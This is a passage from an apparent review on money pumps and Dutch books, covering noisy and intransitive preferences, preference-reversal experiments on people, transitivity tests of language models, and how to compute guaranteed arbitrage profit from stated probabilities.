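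This agent has no preference cycle, yet it willingly accepts each trade and ends up with A and less money. It loses because it pays for differences in value that are gone by the next offer. The exploiter would earn just as much by offering the trades in reverse order. Swapping A for B and back also earns 0.28s per offer, so the exploiter doesn't need three items. An agent with a real cycle and no noise would pay at every step in one direction and refuse every step in the other. An experimenter therefore needs a control path, a sequence of offers matched to the pump but run in reverse or without a cycle, to show which trades the agent accepts even when they don't follow the suspected cycle.

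The formula also limits how much a pump can earn from this kind of noise. If an agent takes half of all free swaps and 10% of those that cost $1, then s is about $0.46, and noise alone could yield at most about 13 cents per offer. If a pump earns much more than that, noise of this kind can't be the only cause.

When the items have different average values, the experimenter has to compare the two directions one swap at a time, because totals can mislead. Loomes and Pogrebna show this with a P-bet, which offers a high chance of a modest prize, and a $-bet, which offers a low chance of a large one. They imagine 100 people who are equally likely to choose either bet over the other, and equally likely to choose either bet or a sure sum of money. People waver more about the $-bet, so if the sure sum rises a little, 27% still choose the $-bet over it but only 7% choose the P-bet. Multiplying the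 probabilities gives 12 or 13 people who choose the $-bet over the money, the money over the P-bet, and the P-bet over the $-bet, but only two or three who show the opposite cycle.

A split of 12 to 3 would pass a standard significance test for systematic cycles, although nobody in the example has one. Checking each choice separately avoids this mistake. An agent with a real cycle would favour the cycle's direction in all three choices. One of those requires choosing the $-bet over the money, and only 27% do.

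### One ordering per session

If the agent draws a complete transitive ordering at the start of a session and keeps it until the end, no pump works within that session. Suppose the agent starts with A and its ordering is BCA, from best to worst. It will pay to swap A for C and pay again to swap C for B, its favourite, but it will then refuse to go back to A, so the exploiter collects only two fees.

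The agent becomes vulnerable when its ordering changes between sessions. Suppose the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB are equally likely. A beats B in ABC and CAB, B beats C in ABC and BCA, and C beats A in BCA and CAB. As in the voting paradox, with sessions in place of voters, each step of the cycle has a two-thirds majority even though the agent's preferences are transitive in every session.

If an exploiter makes one offer per session, at a fee too small to matter to the agent, the agent will accept two-thirds of the offers that move it from A to C to B and back to A, so a full circuit takes four and a half sessions on average. In the reverse direction, the agent accepts a third of the offers and a circuit takes nine sessions on average. The table shows the average amount the exploiter collects per offer in each direction, where c is the fee.

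| Agent | Forward, one session | Reverse, one session | Forward, across sessions | Reverse, across sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cycle, no noise | c | 0 | c | 0 |
| New values at every choice, equal averages | up to 0.28s | up to 0.28s | up to 0.28s | up to 0.28s |
| Equal mix of ABC, BCA and CAB, one per session | no complete circuit | no complete circuit | 0.67c | 0.33c |

A noisy chooser resists a money pump if it keeps one ordering throughout the trading, or if the fee is large compared with the fluctuations in its values. It loses money if its values change between offers and it will pay for the difference each time. Running the trades in reverse tests for a real cycle, because a cycle earns the exploiter more in one direction, while fluctuating values with equal averages earn the same in both. But the experimenter has to run both directions within a session, because across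 sessions a mixture of transitive orderings can produce the same imbalance as a cycle.

An agent that pays across sessions may also be getting something for its money. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) describes a student who meets his adviser three times a week. Offered two places at a time, she picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each 20 times out of 30. She teaches in a different building each day and always chooses the nearer place. If the student charged her a few cents to change the venue, she might pay at every step of the cycle, but she would also get a shorter walk each time. Goods that the agent uses between sessions are therefore a poor choice for a pump.

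### What choice frequencies can show

Weak stochastic transitivity is the simplest test for repeated choices. If an agent chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must choose A over C at least half the time to pass. An agent with one underlying ordering that errs at random less than half the time will pass. But an agent that never has a cyclic preference can still fail, so failing doesn't prove that an agent has a cycle.

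The triangle condition allows for a mixture of transitive orderings. Any single transitive ordering can agree with at most two of the three statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A", so under any mixture the probabilities of those three choices add up to at most 2. The adviser's add up to exactly 2, so she passes. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with another adviser, who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His probabilities add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, so he fails, even though he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity and looks more consistent than she does.

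The triangle condition also means that a mixture can't give all three steps of a cycle a probability above two-thirds. If the agent draws each option's value independently, the limit is lower. Steinhaus and Trybula showed in 1959 that three independent random quantities can each beat the next more than half the time, but that the smallest of the three probabilities can't exceed (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Independent fluctuations can therefore favour one direction round a cycle if the values of different options fluctuate in different ways. But neither kind of noise can explain an agent that takes more than two-thirds of free swaps at every forward step.

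Passing these tests doesn't rule out cycles. *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model* (Birnbaum, 2020) describes a hypothetical group in which a third of people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A; a third have the opposite cycle; and a third rank A above B above C. Two-thirds of the group would choose A over B, two-thirds B over C, and two-thirds A over C. The group passes both tests, although most of its members have cyclic preferences. The same thing can happen with one person whose preferences change over time.

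Birnbaum instead asks each person all three questions twice and compares the whole patterns of answers. A stable cycle should appear both times, but random errors seldom produce the same pattern twice. His true-and-error model assumes that each person has one true pattern, which may be cyclic, and that each question has its own error rate. It then estimates how many people have each pattern.

Researchers can also use Bayesian model comparison, which measures how well a transitive model predicts the data compared with a model that permits any choice probabilities. The Bayes factor is the ratio of the two. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) count a factor above 3.16 as substantial evidence for transitivity, one below 0.316 as substantial evidence against it, and anything between as inconclusive in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*. When the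 data fit a transitive model, the Bayes factor favors it because it allows far fewer sets of choice probabilities. With five options, only 12% of all possible sets satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, and only 5% fit a mixture of orderings.

### Cycles in people's choices

The usual citation for cyclic preferences is a 1969 experiment by the psychologist Amos Tversky. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to cycles, then had them choose 20 times between each pair from a set of five gambles. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that six of the eight broke the triangle condition, but only one by more than chance could explain. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of gambles. Of the 54 data sets, two broke the condition significantly, and both came from the same student. In simulations with choice probabilities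 that did break it, their test detected the violation 77% of the time.

They also show why counting cycles is a poor substitute. The student with the significant violations produced 29 cycles with one set of gambles and 46 with another. Other students produced as many as 55 without significantly violating the condition. Each count covers 200 triads, so someone who chose by coin toss would average 50 cycles.

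*Predictably intransitive preferences* (Butler and Pogrebna, 2018) provides stronger evidence for real cycles. Butler and Pogrebna used the Steinhaus–Trybula result as a guide to designing lotteries. In their most successful triad, X pays £15 with probability two-thirds and £3 otherwise, Y pays £10 for certain, and Z pays £27 with probability one-third and £5 otherwise. X pays more than Y with probability two-thirds, Y pays more than Z with probability two-thirds, and Z pays more than X with probability five-ninths. Someone who always picked the likelier winner would therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

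One hundred students answered questions about 11 triads twice, and each was paid according to one randomly chosen answer. A control triad of ordinary bets produced cycles only 6% of the time, while the other ten averaged 26.5%. That average isn't decisive, because Butler and Pogrebna calculate that errors around a single ordering can produce cycles up to 25% of the time, and an equal mix of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB, drawn afresh for each choice, would produce them a third of the time. But the triad with the £27 prize produced cycles about 60% of the time, well above both figures.

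The repeated answers also suggest that the cycles were more stable than noise would produce. Across the ten triads, students gave the same three answers both times in 366 cases, and 117 of those were cyclic. The half of students who changed their answers less often averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, compared with 4.6 for the other half. If errors had caused the cycles, we would expect the less consistent students to have more of them.

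Butler and Pogrebna also asked students to rank all three lotteries together. In the £27 triad, students chose the certain £10 over Z only 35.5% of the time when those were the only two options, but they ranked the £10 first among all three 48.5% of the time. Anyone who ranks the £10 first must prefer it to Z, so no fixed mixture of orderings can produce both percentages. The students' preferences seem to have depended on which options they were shown, so some of them might escape a pump if they could see all the options before trading.

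Most of the cycles ran in the opposite direction to the one that inspired the design. Students tended to choose Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z. Birnbaum's reanalysis found convincing evidence of this cycle in three of the 11 triads, where he estimated that 51%, 34% and 38% of students had it. The average estimate over all 11 triads was 18%. His model fitted the £27 triad badly, because 33 students dropped the cycle between the two rounds and only 13 adopted it. The ranking task came between the rounds and may have changed some minds. The model did fit the other two triads, so the evidence for real cycles doesn't depend on the £27 triad alone. Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, took the reanalysis as general support for the original finding.

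None of these students had to pay to swap one lottery for another. The cycles are static violations, and nobody knows how large a fee would stop them. But an experimenter who wanted to run a money pump would do better to start with these lotteries than with Tversky's gambles.

### When prices disagree with choices

Noise could also explain preference reversals, in which people choose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010) reviewed decades of these experiments in *Preference Reversals* and asked whether stable preferences with random errors could account for the results. Their model has three unknowns: the share of people who really prefer the P-bet, the error rate when people choose, and the error rate when they name prices.

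The model can fail to fit the data. No combination of preferences and errors exactly reproduces the results of the original 1971 experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, which used hypothetical bets. People chose the P-bet but priced the $-bet higher in 441 of 1,038 cases, and did the opposite in only 32. They favoured the P-bet in both choosing and pricing in 88 cases, and the $-bet in both in 477. If q is the share who really prefer the P-bet, the model can match these counts only if q × (1 − q) is 0.29, but that product can never exceed 0.25.

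When payments rewarded honest prices, reversals fell only from 40.9% to 36.2% of cases, but Berg and colleagues found that the error model now fitted the data as well as any model could. A follow-up, *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, 2013), reported that playing out the bets, without paying anyone for the results, was enough to make the data compatible with random error. The reversal rate fell only from 41% to 39%, but the gap between how often people favoured the P-bet in their choices and in their prices shrank from 28 percentage points to 11. The reversal rate is therefore a poor guide to whether an exploiter would find a consistent direction to trade in.

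Loomes and Pogrebna had 184 people choose repeatedly between each bet and a range of guaranteed sums, then used those choices to infer how much each person valued each bet. Only 13 people showed a reversal. But when the same people stated their values directly, with a reward for accuracy, 117 showed the usual reversal and one showed the opposite. Of the 117, 85 valued the $-bet at more than £12, the most the P-bet could pay, yet still chose the P-bet all eight times.

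Random error can't produce a split of 117 to 1 in people whose choices were so steady, and the error model from the earlier review has no valid solution for these numbers. Paying people to state honest prices evidently doesn't always remove the pattern. But the contrast with the 13 reversals shows that the inconsistency is between people's choices and their stated prices, not in a cycle among the choices. An exploiter who could only offer swaps would therefore have little opportunity to profit, while one who could also buy and sell at the stated prices would have much more. Economists have run trades of this second kind.

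### Cycles in language models

Song and colleagues gave ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models the same kind of test that Tversky gave students. The models chose between hypothetical gambles from five sets, worded in six ways, making 60,000 choices in total. Of the 600 Bayes factors, only 11 gave substantial evidence against transitivity. Ten were against a mixture of orderings and one was against weak stochastic transitivity. All 11 came from models that Meta had tuned for chat or following instructions, and seven came from Llama 3 8B Instruct.

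This result is weaker evidence of coherent preferences than it looks, because Song and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers. A model that always picked the gamble shown first would choose each gamble in a pair 50% of the time and satisfy both definitions of transitivity without comparing the gambles.

Two tests from 2026 examined this problem more closely in newer models. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven moral principles, such as loyalty and fairness. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. The researchers turned reasoning mode off and read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output.

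In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking. Coin tosses would rank seven principles consistently in only about one set in 400. But the model followed its ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair in only eight sets, six of them from GPT-5.2. Only 13 sets fitted a mixture of rankings. As with the adviser's 90% and 70% choices, a set can fit one ranking and still fail the mixture test, because the majorities point in a consistent order but no mixture of rankings would produce those percentages.

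Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models passed both the single-ranking and the mixture tests, but with rankings that matched none of their individual sets. Averaging can therefore create an ordering as well as a cycle. The order effect matters as much as the cycles for a money pump, because an exploiter who decides which item to name first might be able to lead a model through the cycle in either direction.

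*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether one noisy ordering could explain the cycles in seven open-weight models, using a stricter condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If an agent usually chooses A over B and B over C, it must choose A over C at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. Any agent with fixed average values and the same independent noise on every option satisfies this condition. The models violated it by more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. In one runaway-car dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

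A mixture of orderings often predicted the models' choices better. For the car dilemmas, the effective number of orderings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, with 2.6 for human respondents. Chawla and colleagues suggest that models absorb the incompatible values of many writers. That can't be the whole explanation, because predicting some models' answers to a factual question, which of two American cities has more people, also took several orderings. The comparison didn't include a statistical model with a real cycle, so a good fit for the mixture doesn't rule one out.

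Each comparison was also sampled separately, so the results don't show how long a model keeps the same preference ordering. If it keeps one ordering throughout a conversation, an exploiter can complete a cycle of trades only across several conversations. If it draws a new ordering for each answer, one conversation may be enough.

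## Running money pumps on people

An exploiter can turn a preference reversal into a money pump by using money as one of the three items in the cycle. Someone who chooses the P-bet over the $-bet, but prices the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3, seems to prefer the P-bet to the $-bet, the $-bet to $4, and $4 to the P-bet. The exploiter sells this person the $-bet, swaps it for the P-bet, and buys the P-bet back for less than the person paid for the $-bet. Economists have run this pump on volunteers for real money since the 1980s. They required people to make any trade their answers implied, so the experiments show how people respond to a loss but not whether they would have refused the trades that caused it.

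### An interview with a student

Sarah Lichtenstein talked a college student through such a pump after he had taken part in one of her experiments with Paul Slovic, and the two researchers reproduce part of the transcript. Bet A, the $-bet, offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600 points and otherwise lost 150. Bet B, the P-bet, offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and otherwise lost 100. The bets are worth almost the same on average, about 385 points for A and 386 for B. The student chose B all three times he saw the pair. He also priced each bet three times, at 500, 650 and 550 points for A and at 400 every time for B.

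The mismatch didn't bother him. He chose B because he would almost certainly win it, whereas he would probably lose A. He had priced A at roughly a third of 1,600, and B at 400 because that was the most it could pay. He conceded that his reasoning might not be very good, but he had "no qualms" about it. He doubted Lichtenstein could persuade him the pattern was irrational, though he told her she could try.

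She proposed a game with three trades.

| Trade | Student gives | Student gets | Student's points so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 550 points | Bet A | −550 |
| 2 | Bet A | Bet B | −550 |
| 3 | Bet B | 401 points | −149 |

The student agreed that if A was worth 550 points to him, it was reasonable to pay 550 for it. He agreed to swap A for B because B was "a sure thing", and then noticed that he was losing money. Lichtenstein offered him 401 points for B, one more than his own price, and he accepted. He laughed and asked how many times they were going to do this. He again had neither bet, and she was 149 points ahead.

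He understood the problem but couldn't find an answer he was happy to change. He could have escaped by cutting his price for A to 399 or less, but he wouldn't have sold the bet for that. He could also have escaped by choosing A, but he still thought he would be happier playing B. He said he might change something with more time to think, and that he would look at the 550 first. Lichtenstein told him that she had pushed him as far as she could without insulting him.

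He had good reason to accept the third trade, because 401 points is more than B can ever pay. His expensive decision was the first, when he agreed to pay 550 points for a bet worth 385 on average. Lichtenstein could have stopped there with an expected gain of 165 points, more than the full pump earned her. The other two trades made her gain certain and made it harder to explain his loss as a matter of taste, since someone who enjoys long shots might happily pay 550 points for A but has no obvious reason to pay 149 points for nothing.

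The student could have refused any of these trades, although it is easier to agree with an experimenter who is arguing a point than to hand over money. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) found that people at a Las Vegas casino did reverse their preferences with their own money at stake. Players bought 250 chips, mostly at 5 or 10 cents each, and 44 people, including seven who worked as dealers in the city, completed at least one game. When the bets favoured the player, they chose the P-bet 229 times and priced the $-bet higher in 185 of those cases (81%). They made the opposite reversal in only 25 of the 255 cases where they chose the $-bet.

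Lichtenstein and Slovic think that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down for the risk, but not far enough. This inflates the price of the $-bet because its prize is so large. It affects choices much less, because there is no single number to start from. The casino game also included unfavourable bets, which players could pay the dealer to take away. They tended to offer too much to get rid of the $-bet, which had a large possible loss. A habit of asking high prices, or a wish to play as many bets as possible, would have led them to offer less.

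The economists David Grether and Charles Plott designed the experiments in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) to discredit earlier work on preference reversal, but their results confirmed it. Braga's *Preference Reversal* (2003) reports that 56% of unpaid participants' choices of the P-bet conflicted with the prices they gave, compared with 70% when participants played for real money. Braga points out that paid participants chose the P-bet less often, so the usual reversal fell slightly as a share of all choices, from 29% to 26%.

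### Trades that people could not refuse

Grether and Plott used a standard procedure to get participants to price bets honestly. The participant owns a bet and names the lowest price they would sell it for. A random device then makes an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for the amount offered. Otherwise, they keep the bet and play it. Asking too much can't raise the offer, and it may cause the participant to miss an offer they would rather have taken.

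The economist Glenn Harrison estimated that inconsistent answers in this procedure cost participants only about 0.6 cents per decision on average. Braga replies that the true cost may be several times higher, because nobody can observe what a bet is worth to someone. By contrast, a pump costs the participant the whole difference between the two prices, and the loss is much easier to notice.

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage* (1985), Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien tested whether a loss of this kind changes people's answers. Each participant chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all 12 bets, then repeated both tasks in a second run. In the pump treatment, the experimenters took each participant once round the cycle for every pair with a reversal. For example, someone who chose the P-bet but priced it at $3 and the $-bet at $5 lost $2 of their initial $7. The experimenters didn't mention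 the pump beforehand, but they did say they could carry out any transaction that matched participants' answers.

After participants experienced the pump once, their average number of reversals fell from 2.42 to 1.60, and the average difference between the two prices in a reversal fell from $3.27 to $1.77. In a comparison group that didn't face the pump, reversals fell only from 1.89 to 1.68, but the price difference still fell from $4.79 to $3.41. Multiplying the two averages gives a rough estimate of the exploiter's take per person, which fell from about $7.90 to $2.80 in the pump group. In the comparison group, the amount a pump would have taken fell from about $9.10 to $5.70. Practice alone therefore seems to have produced some of the improvement.

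The smaller differences show that participants brought their prices closer together. It is less clear how much they changed their choices, because Berg and colleagues separated the two kinds of reversal only for a group without the pump.

Chu and Chu (1990) taught the lesson more directly in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings*. As Braga describes it, 83 participants saw one pair of bets at a time, said which bet they preferred and named a fair price for each. They knew they would have to make any trade that fitted their answers. Anyone who reversed went once round the pump for real money and then answered the same questions again, repeating this until their answers were consistent. The 29 people who reversed on the first pair took an average of 1.7 rounds to stop reversing.

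Most of the 29 participants who reversed on the first pair learned from losing money. Only five of them reversed on the second pair, and none did on the third. Across all 83 participants, reversals fell from 29 on the first pair to 16 on the second and seven on the third. By the third pair, participants who had already reversed and lost money were less likely to reverse than those who hadn't (one of 40, compared with six of 43), though these numbers are small.

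Even so, participants may not have worked out what they wanted. Braga notes that they could never play the bets, so their preferences between them didn't affect their earnings. They could have protected themselves by naming the same price for both bets in every pair.

*Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001; journal version 2003) looked for effects of being pumped on other kinds of decisions. According to *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007), participants who had faced an enforced pump also became more consistent about hypothetical lotteries that the experimenters couldn't pump, with prizes such as seeing a grizzly bear. They did so mainly by lowering their price for the $-bet, the answer that Lichtenstein's student had been so reluctant to revise.

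Real losses may not be necessary. In *Rationality Crossovers* (Cherry and Shogren, 2007), some participants only heard about money pumps through made-up examples, and the effects were similar. With both real and hypothetical pumps, participants also tended to put lower values on other low-probability lotteries that weren't part of a pair. They may have learned a simple rule of being careful about putting high prices on long shots. That rule would protect them from this pump, but it wouldn't help someone whose choices between three lotteries form a cycle.

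There is little evidence about what people do when they can refuse each trade. They would then be making a series of choices, a setting in which Loomes and Pogrebna found few reversals. Someone who prices a bet at £5 might therefore refuse to buy it from a stranger for £5. An experimenter could test this by collecting people's prices first, later offering them the same trades with the freedom to refuse, and comparing the amount they actually lose with the loss calculated from their prices.

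### The gap between buying and selling prices

In the first trade of her game, Lichtenstein asked the student to pay the price he had given for A, which he understood as the amount he would sell it for. Many people would refuse such a trade, because people often demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Suppose the student would sell A for 550 points but pay only 350 for it. If Lichtenstein asked for 550, he would refuse and the pump would not start. If she lowered her price to 350, she could complete the three trades but would lose 51 points, because she would have to pay 401 for B at the end.

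The pump makes money only if the person would pay more for the $-bet than they would accept for the P-bet. Most experiments on preference reversal compare two selling prices, so a reversal in their data doesn't show that this condition holds. Asking for buying prices also makes the usual reversal less common. According to Braga, when Lichtenstein and Slovic asked for buying prices in 1971, the usual reversal made up 27.1% of cases and the opposite reversal 12.7%, compared with 42.5% and 3.1% for selling prices.

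Loomes and colleagues measured all four prices. They had 175 students at the University of East Anglia, in groups of five or seven, buy and sell two bets in auctions. The $-bet offered a 19% chance of £18, and the P-bet an 81% chance of £4. The students went through six rounds of each auction and chose between the bets at the end. The last two rows of the table show the difference between the average prices, calculated first by treating the selling price of the $-bet as what people would pay for it, and then by using the price they actually offered.

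| Average across 175 people | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Would sell the $-bet for | £5.39 | £4.14 |
| Would pay for the $-bet | £3.93 | £3.61 |
| Would sell the P-bet for | £3.49 | £3.15 |
| Would pay for the P-bet | £2.90 | £2.75 |
| Pump margin using selling prices only | £1.90 | £0.99 |
| Pump margin using the correct prices | £0.44 | £0.46 |

These margins don't predict profit, because the averages include the many students who chose the $-bet and so would have refused to swap it for the P-bet. But they show that ignoring the gap makes the first-round margin more than four times too large. By the sixth round, the margin based on selling prices had almost halved. The correct one had hardly changed, because people were offering less for the $-bet but were also willing to accept less for the P-bet.

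An enforced pump removes this protection, because the experimenter treats one stated price as both a buying price and a selling price. The experimenter asks participants for the lowest amount they would accept, but may then require them to pay that amount. To avoid this conflict, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien also ran the experiment with a second pricing procedure, and the results were much the same. This suggests that the wording of the instruction didn't produce the reversals, but it doesn't show how many participants would have agreed to buy if they had been free to decline.

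### Whether markets teach people to be consistent

Loomes and colleagues argue that enforced pumps are weak evidence about ordinary markets. Unsurprisingly, people change their answers after an obvious loss within minutes. Outside the laboratory, the researchers say, people usually meet open money pumps only in confidence tricks. People protect themselves with simple rules that don't require consistent preferences, such as ignoring unsolicited offers at the door or by email. A firm that profits from customers' inconsistency over time seldom has to lead them through such an obvious cycle of trades.

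Competition also makes a money pump hard to sustain. Suppose one dealer sells A to the student for 550 points and buys B from him for 401. A rival could sell him A for 540 and pay 411 for B, and would still make 129 points. Other dealers could undercut the rival in the same way until the student lost almost nothing, even if his preferences stayed just as inconsistent. As Loomes and colleagues point out, a money pump needs an exploiter with exclusive access to the customer.

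The opposing view is that markets not only protect inconsistent people but also help them discover what they want. Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. He thought people have stable preferences but may act erratically when a task is new to them. With practice, feedback and incentives, their decisions come to reflect those preferences, and eventually they also learn to anticipate how rational other people will be. In *The Market*, List and Millimet (2004) likewise report considerable evidence that market experience makes people more rational.

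The main support for this view comes from the preference reversal experiments in Cox and Grether's *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1996). Groups of five people sold each bet in five successive auctions, saw the results each time, and then chose between the bets. In one type of auction, the person who asked for the least sold the bet at the second-lowest asking price. When paid participants chose the P-bet, they had asked more for the $-bet in 75% of cases at first, but in only 28% by the fifth auction. When they chose the $-bet, the share of cases in which they had asked more for the P-bet rose from 8% to 33%, so the reversals no longer went clearly in one direction. When people instead priced the bets individually against random offers, the usual reversal fell from 73% to 40%, but the opposite one also fell, from 11% to zero.

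Cox and Grether also used a clock auction in which the price kept falling until only one person was still willing to sell, so participants had to keep choosing between the bet and the current price. Among those with real money at stake, 62% of P-bet choices and 73% of $-bet choices conflicted with the first prices, so even at the start the errors didn't favour the usual direction. This could make it harder to exploit people who can refuse offers, because each offer would also require them to choose. But participants chose the $-bet only 11 times, too few for the 73% to be reliable.

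Peter Bohm found a similar result in a market without repetition. In his experiment, which Braga describes, 32 finance students bid for payments of 1,000 kronor in three months or 1,200 kronor in 15 months. Among students who bid real money, reversals were about equally common in both directions, at 15% and 18%. In groups making only hypothetical decisions, between 62% and 81% of those who chose the earlier payment put a higher value on the later one. Some of these groups were also familiar with finance, so familiarity alone doesn't explain the low rates among students who bid real money.

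However, repeated auctions can make answers look more consistent for other reasons. In a five-person selling auction, the second-lowest asking price is below what most people asked. If people treat that price as a hint about what the bet is worth, they will ask for less next time. They are likely to lower their price for the $-bet most, because they are less sure of its value. Loomes and colleagues call this shaping, and Cox and Grether's data show that asking prices followed earlier market prices. Braga suggests that sellers may instead have lowered their price for the $-bet because they had seen it lose, since four of the five had to keep and play their bet after each auction.

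Loomes and colleagues designed their own auctions to limit the effect of shaping. They set the price at the median bid or asking price, so that it wouldn't pull most people in one direction. They didn't play any bets until the end of the experiment, so the market was the only source of feedback. The average gap between selling and buying prices fell from £1.46 to £0.53 for the $-bet and from £0.60 to £0.40 for the P-bet. Among the traders whose bids set the market price, the remaining gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

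The total number of preference reversals barely changed. With selling prices, 49 people made the usual reversal in the first round and 10 made the opposite one. By the sixth round, the numbers were 42 and 19, so the total rose slightly. With buying prices, the numbers went from 39 and 10 to 41 and 12. Loomes and colleagues asked for prices through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person would pay £6, so reversals can persist even when people don't have to come up with a number themselves.

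An auction corrects only some mistakes. Suppose a bet is worth £3 to someone who bids £4 for it. If the market price is £3.50, she pays more than the bet is worth to her and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is £5, she doesn't buy, and if it is £2, she gets a bargain, so she doesn't learn in either case that her bid was too high. People whose bids are close to the market price therefore have the most chance to learn. But Loomes and colleagues found that, of the 58 people whose asking prices for both bets were close to the market price in the last round, 17 still made the usual reversal and only five made the opposite one.

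They suggest that the buying-selling gap shrank because it comes partly from bargaining habits, which people drop once they understand the auction. Starting from the prize and adjusting too little is a different kind of mistake. People can't learn from a market price alone that they have overvalued a long shot, especially if the other traders have overvalued it too. In these auctions, the average buying and selling prices of the $-bet stayed above its expected value of £3.42 throughout.

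Cox and Grether's participants could also learn from playing the bets. Kim and Hoffman show in *Pre-Play Learning and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* that this kind of experience can matter without a market or a money pump. They recruited 77 people on a university campus and let some of them watch each bet play out ten times before making any decisions. The bets were dollar versions of those in Lichtenstein's interview. Among people who chose the P-bet and priced the two bets differently, 9 of the 16 who had not seen the demonstration priced the $-bet higher, compared with 7 of the 26 who had.

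The demonstration didn't significantly change the price of either bet across the whole group. But among people who chose the P-bet, those who had watched the demonstration asked an average of $5.16 for the P-bet and $4.41 for the $-bet, while those who hadn't watched it asked $3.94 and $4.26. The watchers' prices agree with their choices, so this pump wouldn't work on them at those averages. However, the P-bet pays at most $4, so on average they asked more for it than they could win.

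## Computing the guaranteed profit against stated probabilities

An experimenter can calculate a Dutch book's guaranteed profit without placing any bets. Once an agent has stated its probabilities for a set of related events, a computer can search every combination of bets at those prices for the one with the largest guaranteed profit. This computed extraction rests on the same assumption as the enforced money pumps, that the agent would buy or sell at any price it has stated. Most recent work of this kind uses language models because they can answer hundreds of thousands of questions at little cost.

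### Finding the best set of bets

The experimenter first chooses events that are related by definition, such as an event and its opposite, or a range of numbers and the smaller ranges that make it up. The agent states a probability for each event. The experimenter then lists every possible combination of the events occurring or not occurring. Two unrelated events allow four combinations, while an event and its opposite allow only two.

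The last step is a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. Let p be the stated probability of an event and b the exploiter's stake on it, where a negative stake is a bet against the event. The bet brings in b × (1 − p) if the event happens and −b × p if it doesn't. The program finds the stakes that maximise the exploiter's lowest total profit across all outcomes, with the sizes of the stakes adding up to at most 1. Without that limit, the exploiter could double the profit from a winning set of bets by doubling the stakes. The resulting maximum is the arbitrage profit, the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked. The agent with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain loses $0.20 on two $1 tickets, so the arbitrage profit is 0.10.

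Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their study of stock forecasts, which measures a stock's next daily return in units of its recent standard deviation. In one set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1. These add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 for the whole range from −1 to 1. The exploiter buys a $1 ticket on each part and sells the model a $1 ticket on the whole range.

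| Exploiter's bet | Return between −1 and 0 | Return between 0 and 1 | Any other return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy lower part at $0.4000 | +$0.6000 | −$0.4000 | −$0.4000 |
| Buy upper part at $0.3833 | −$0.3833 | +$0.6167 | −$0.3833 |
| Sell whole at $0.8167 | −$0.1833 | −$0.1833 | +$0.8167 |
| Total | +$0.0334 | +$0.0334 | +$0.0334 |

The three tickets have a combined face value of $3, so the arbitrage profit is 0.0334/3, or 0.0111. The model had stated probabilities for 14 events, but the best set of bets used only these three.

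### What the arbitrage profit measures

De Finetti's theorem explains why this search catches every inconsistency in the stated probabilities. A set of stated probabilities is safe from every Dutch book exactly when some probability distribution over the outcomes would produce all of them (Andrews, 2026, *Revealed Rationality*). If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an average profit of zero under it. No set of those bets can then profit in every outcome, because its average profit would have to be positive. If no such distribution exists, some set of bets does profit in every outcome, and the linear program will find one. An agent with an arbitrage profit of zero would therefore pass any other test of whether those same answers obey the laws of probability.

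The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the agent's forecast to the nearest coherent one, where the distance between two forecasts is their largest difference on any single event. This follows from a game in which an opponent responds to the exploiter's stakes by choosing the probabilities of the outcomes. The opponent can do no better than pick the exploiter's worst outcome, so the game has the same value as the linear program. By the minimax theorem, the value stays the same if the opponent has to choose first. The exploiter then does best by staking everything on the event with the largest gap between the opponent's probability and the agent's price. The opponent therefore chooses the coherent forecast that makes the largest gap as small as possible. In the stock example, raising the probability of each part by 0.0111 and lowering that of the whole by 0.0111 makes the parts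 add up to the whole.

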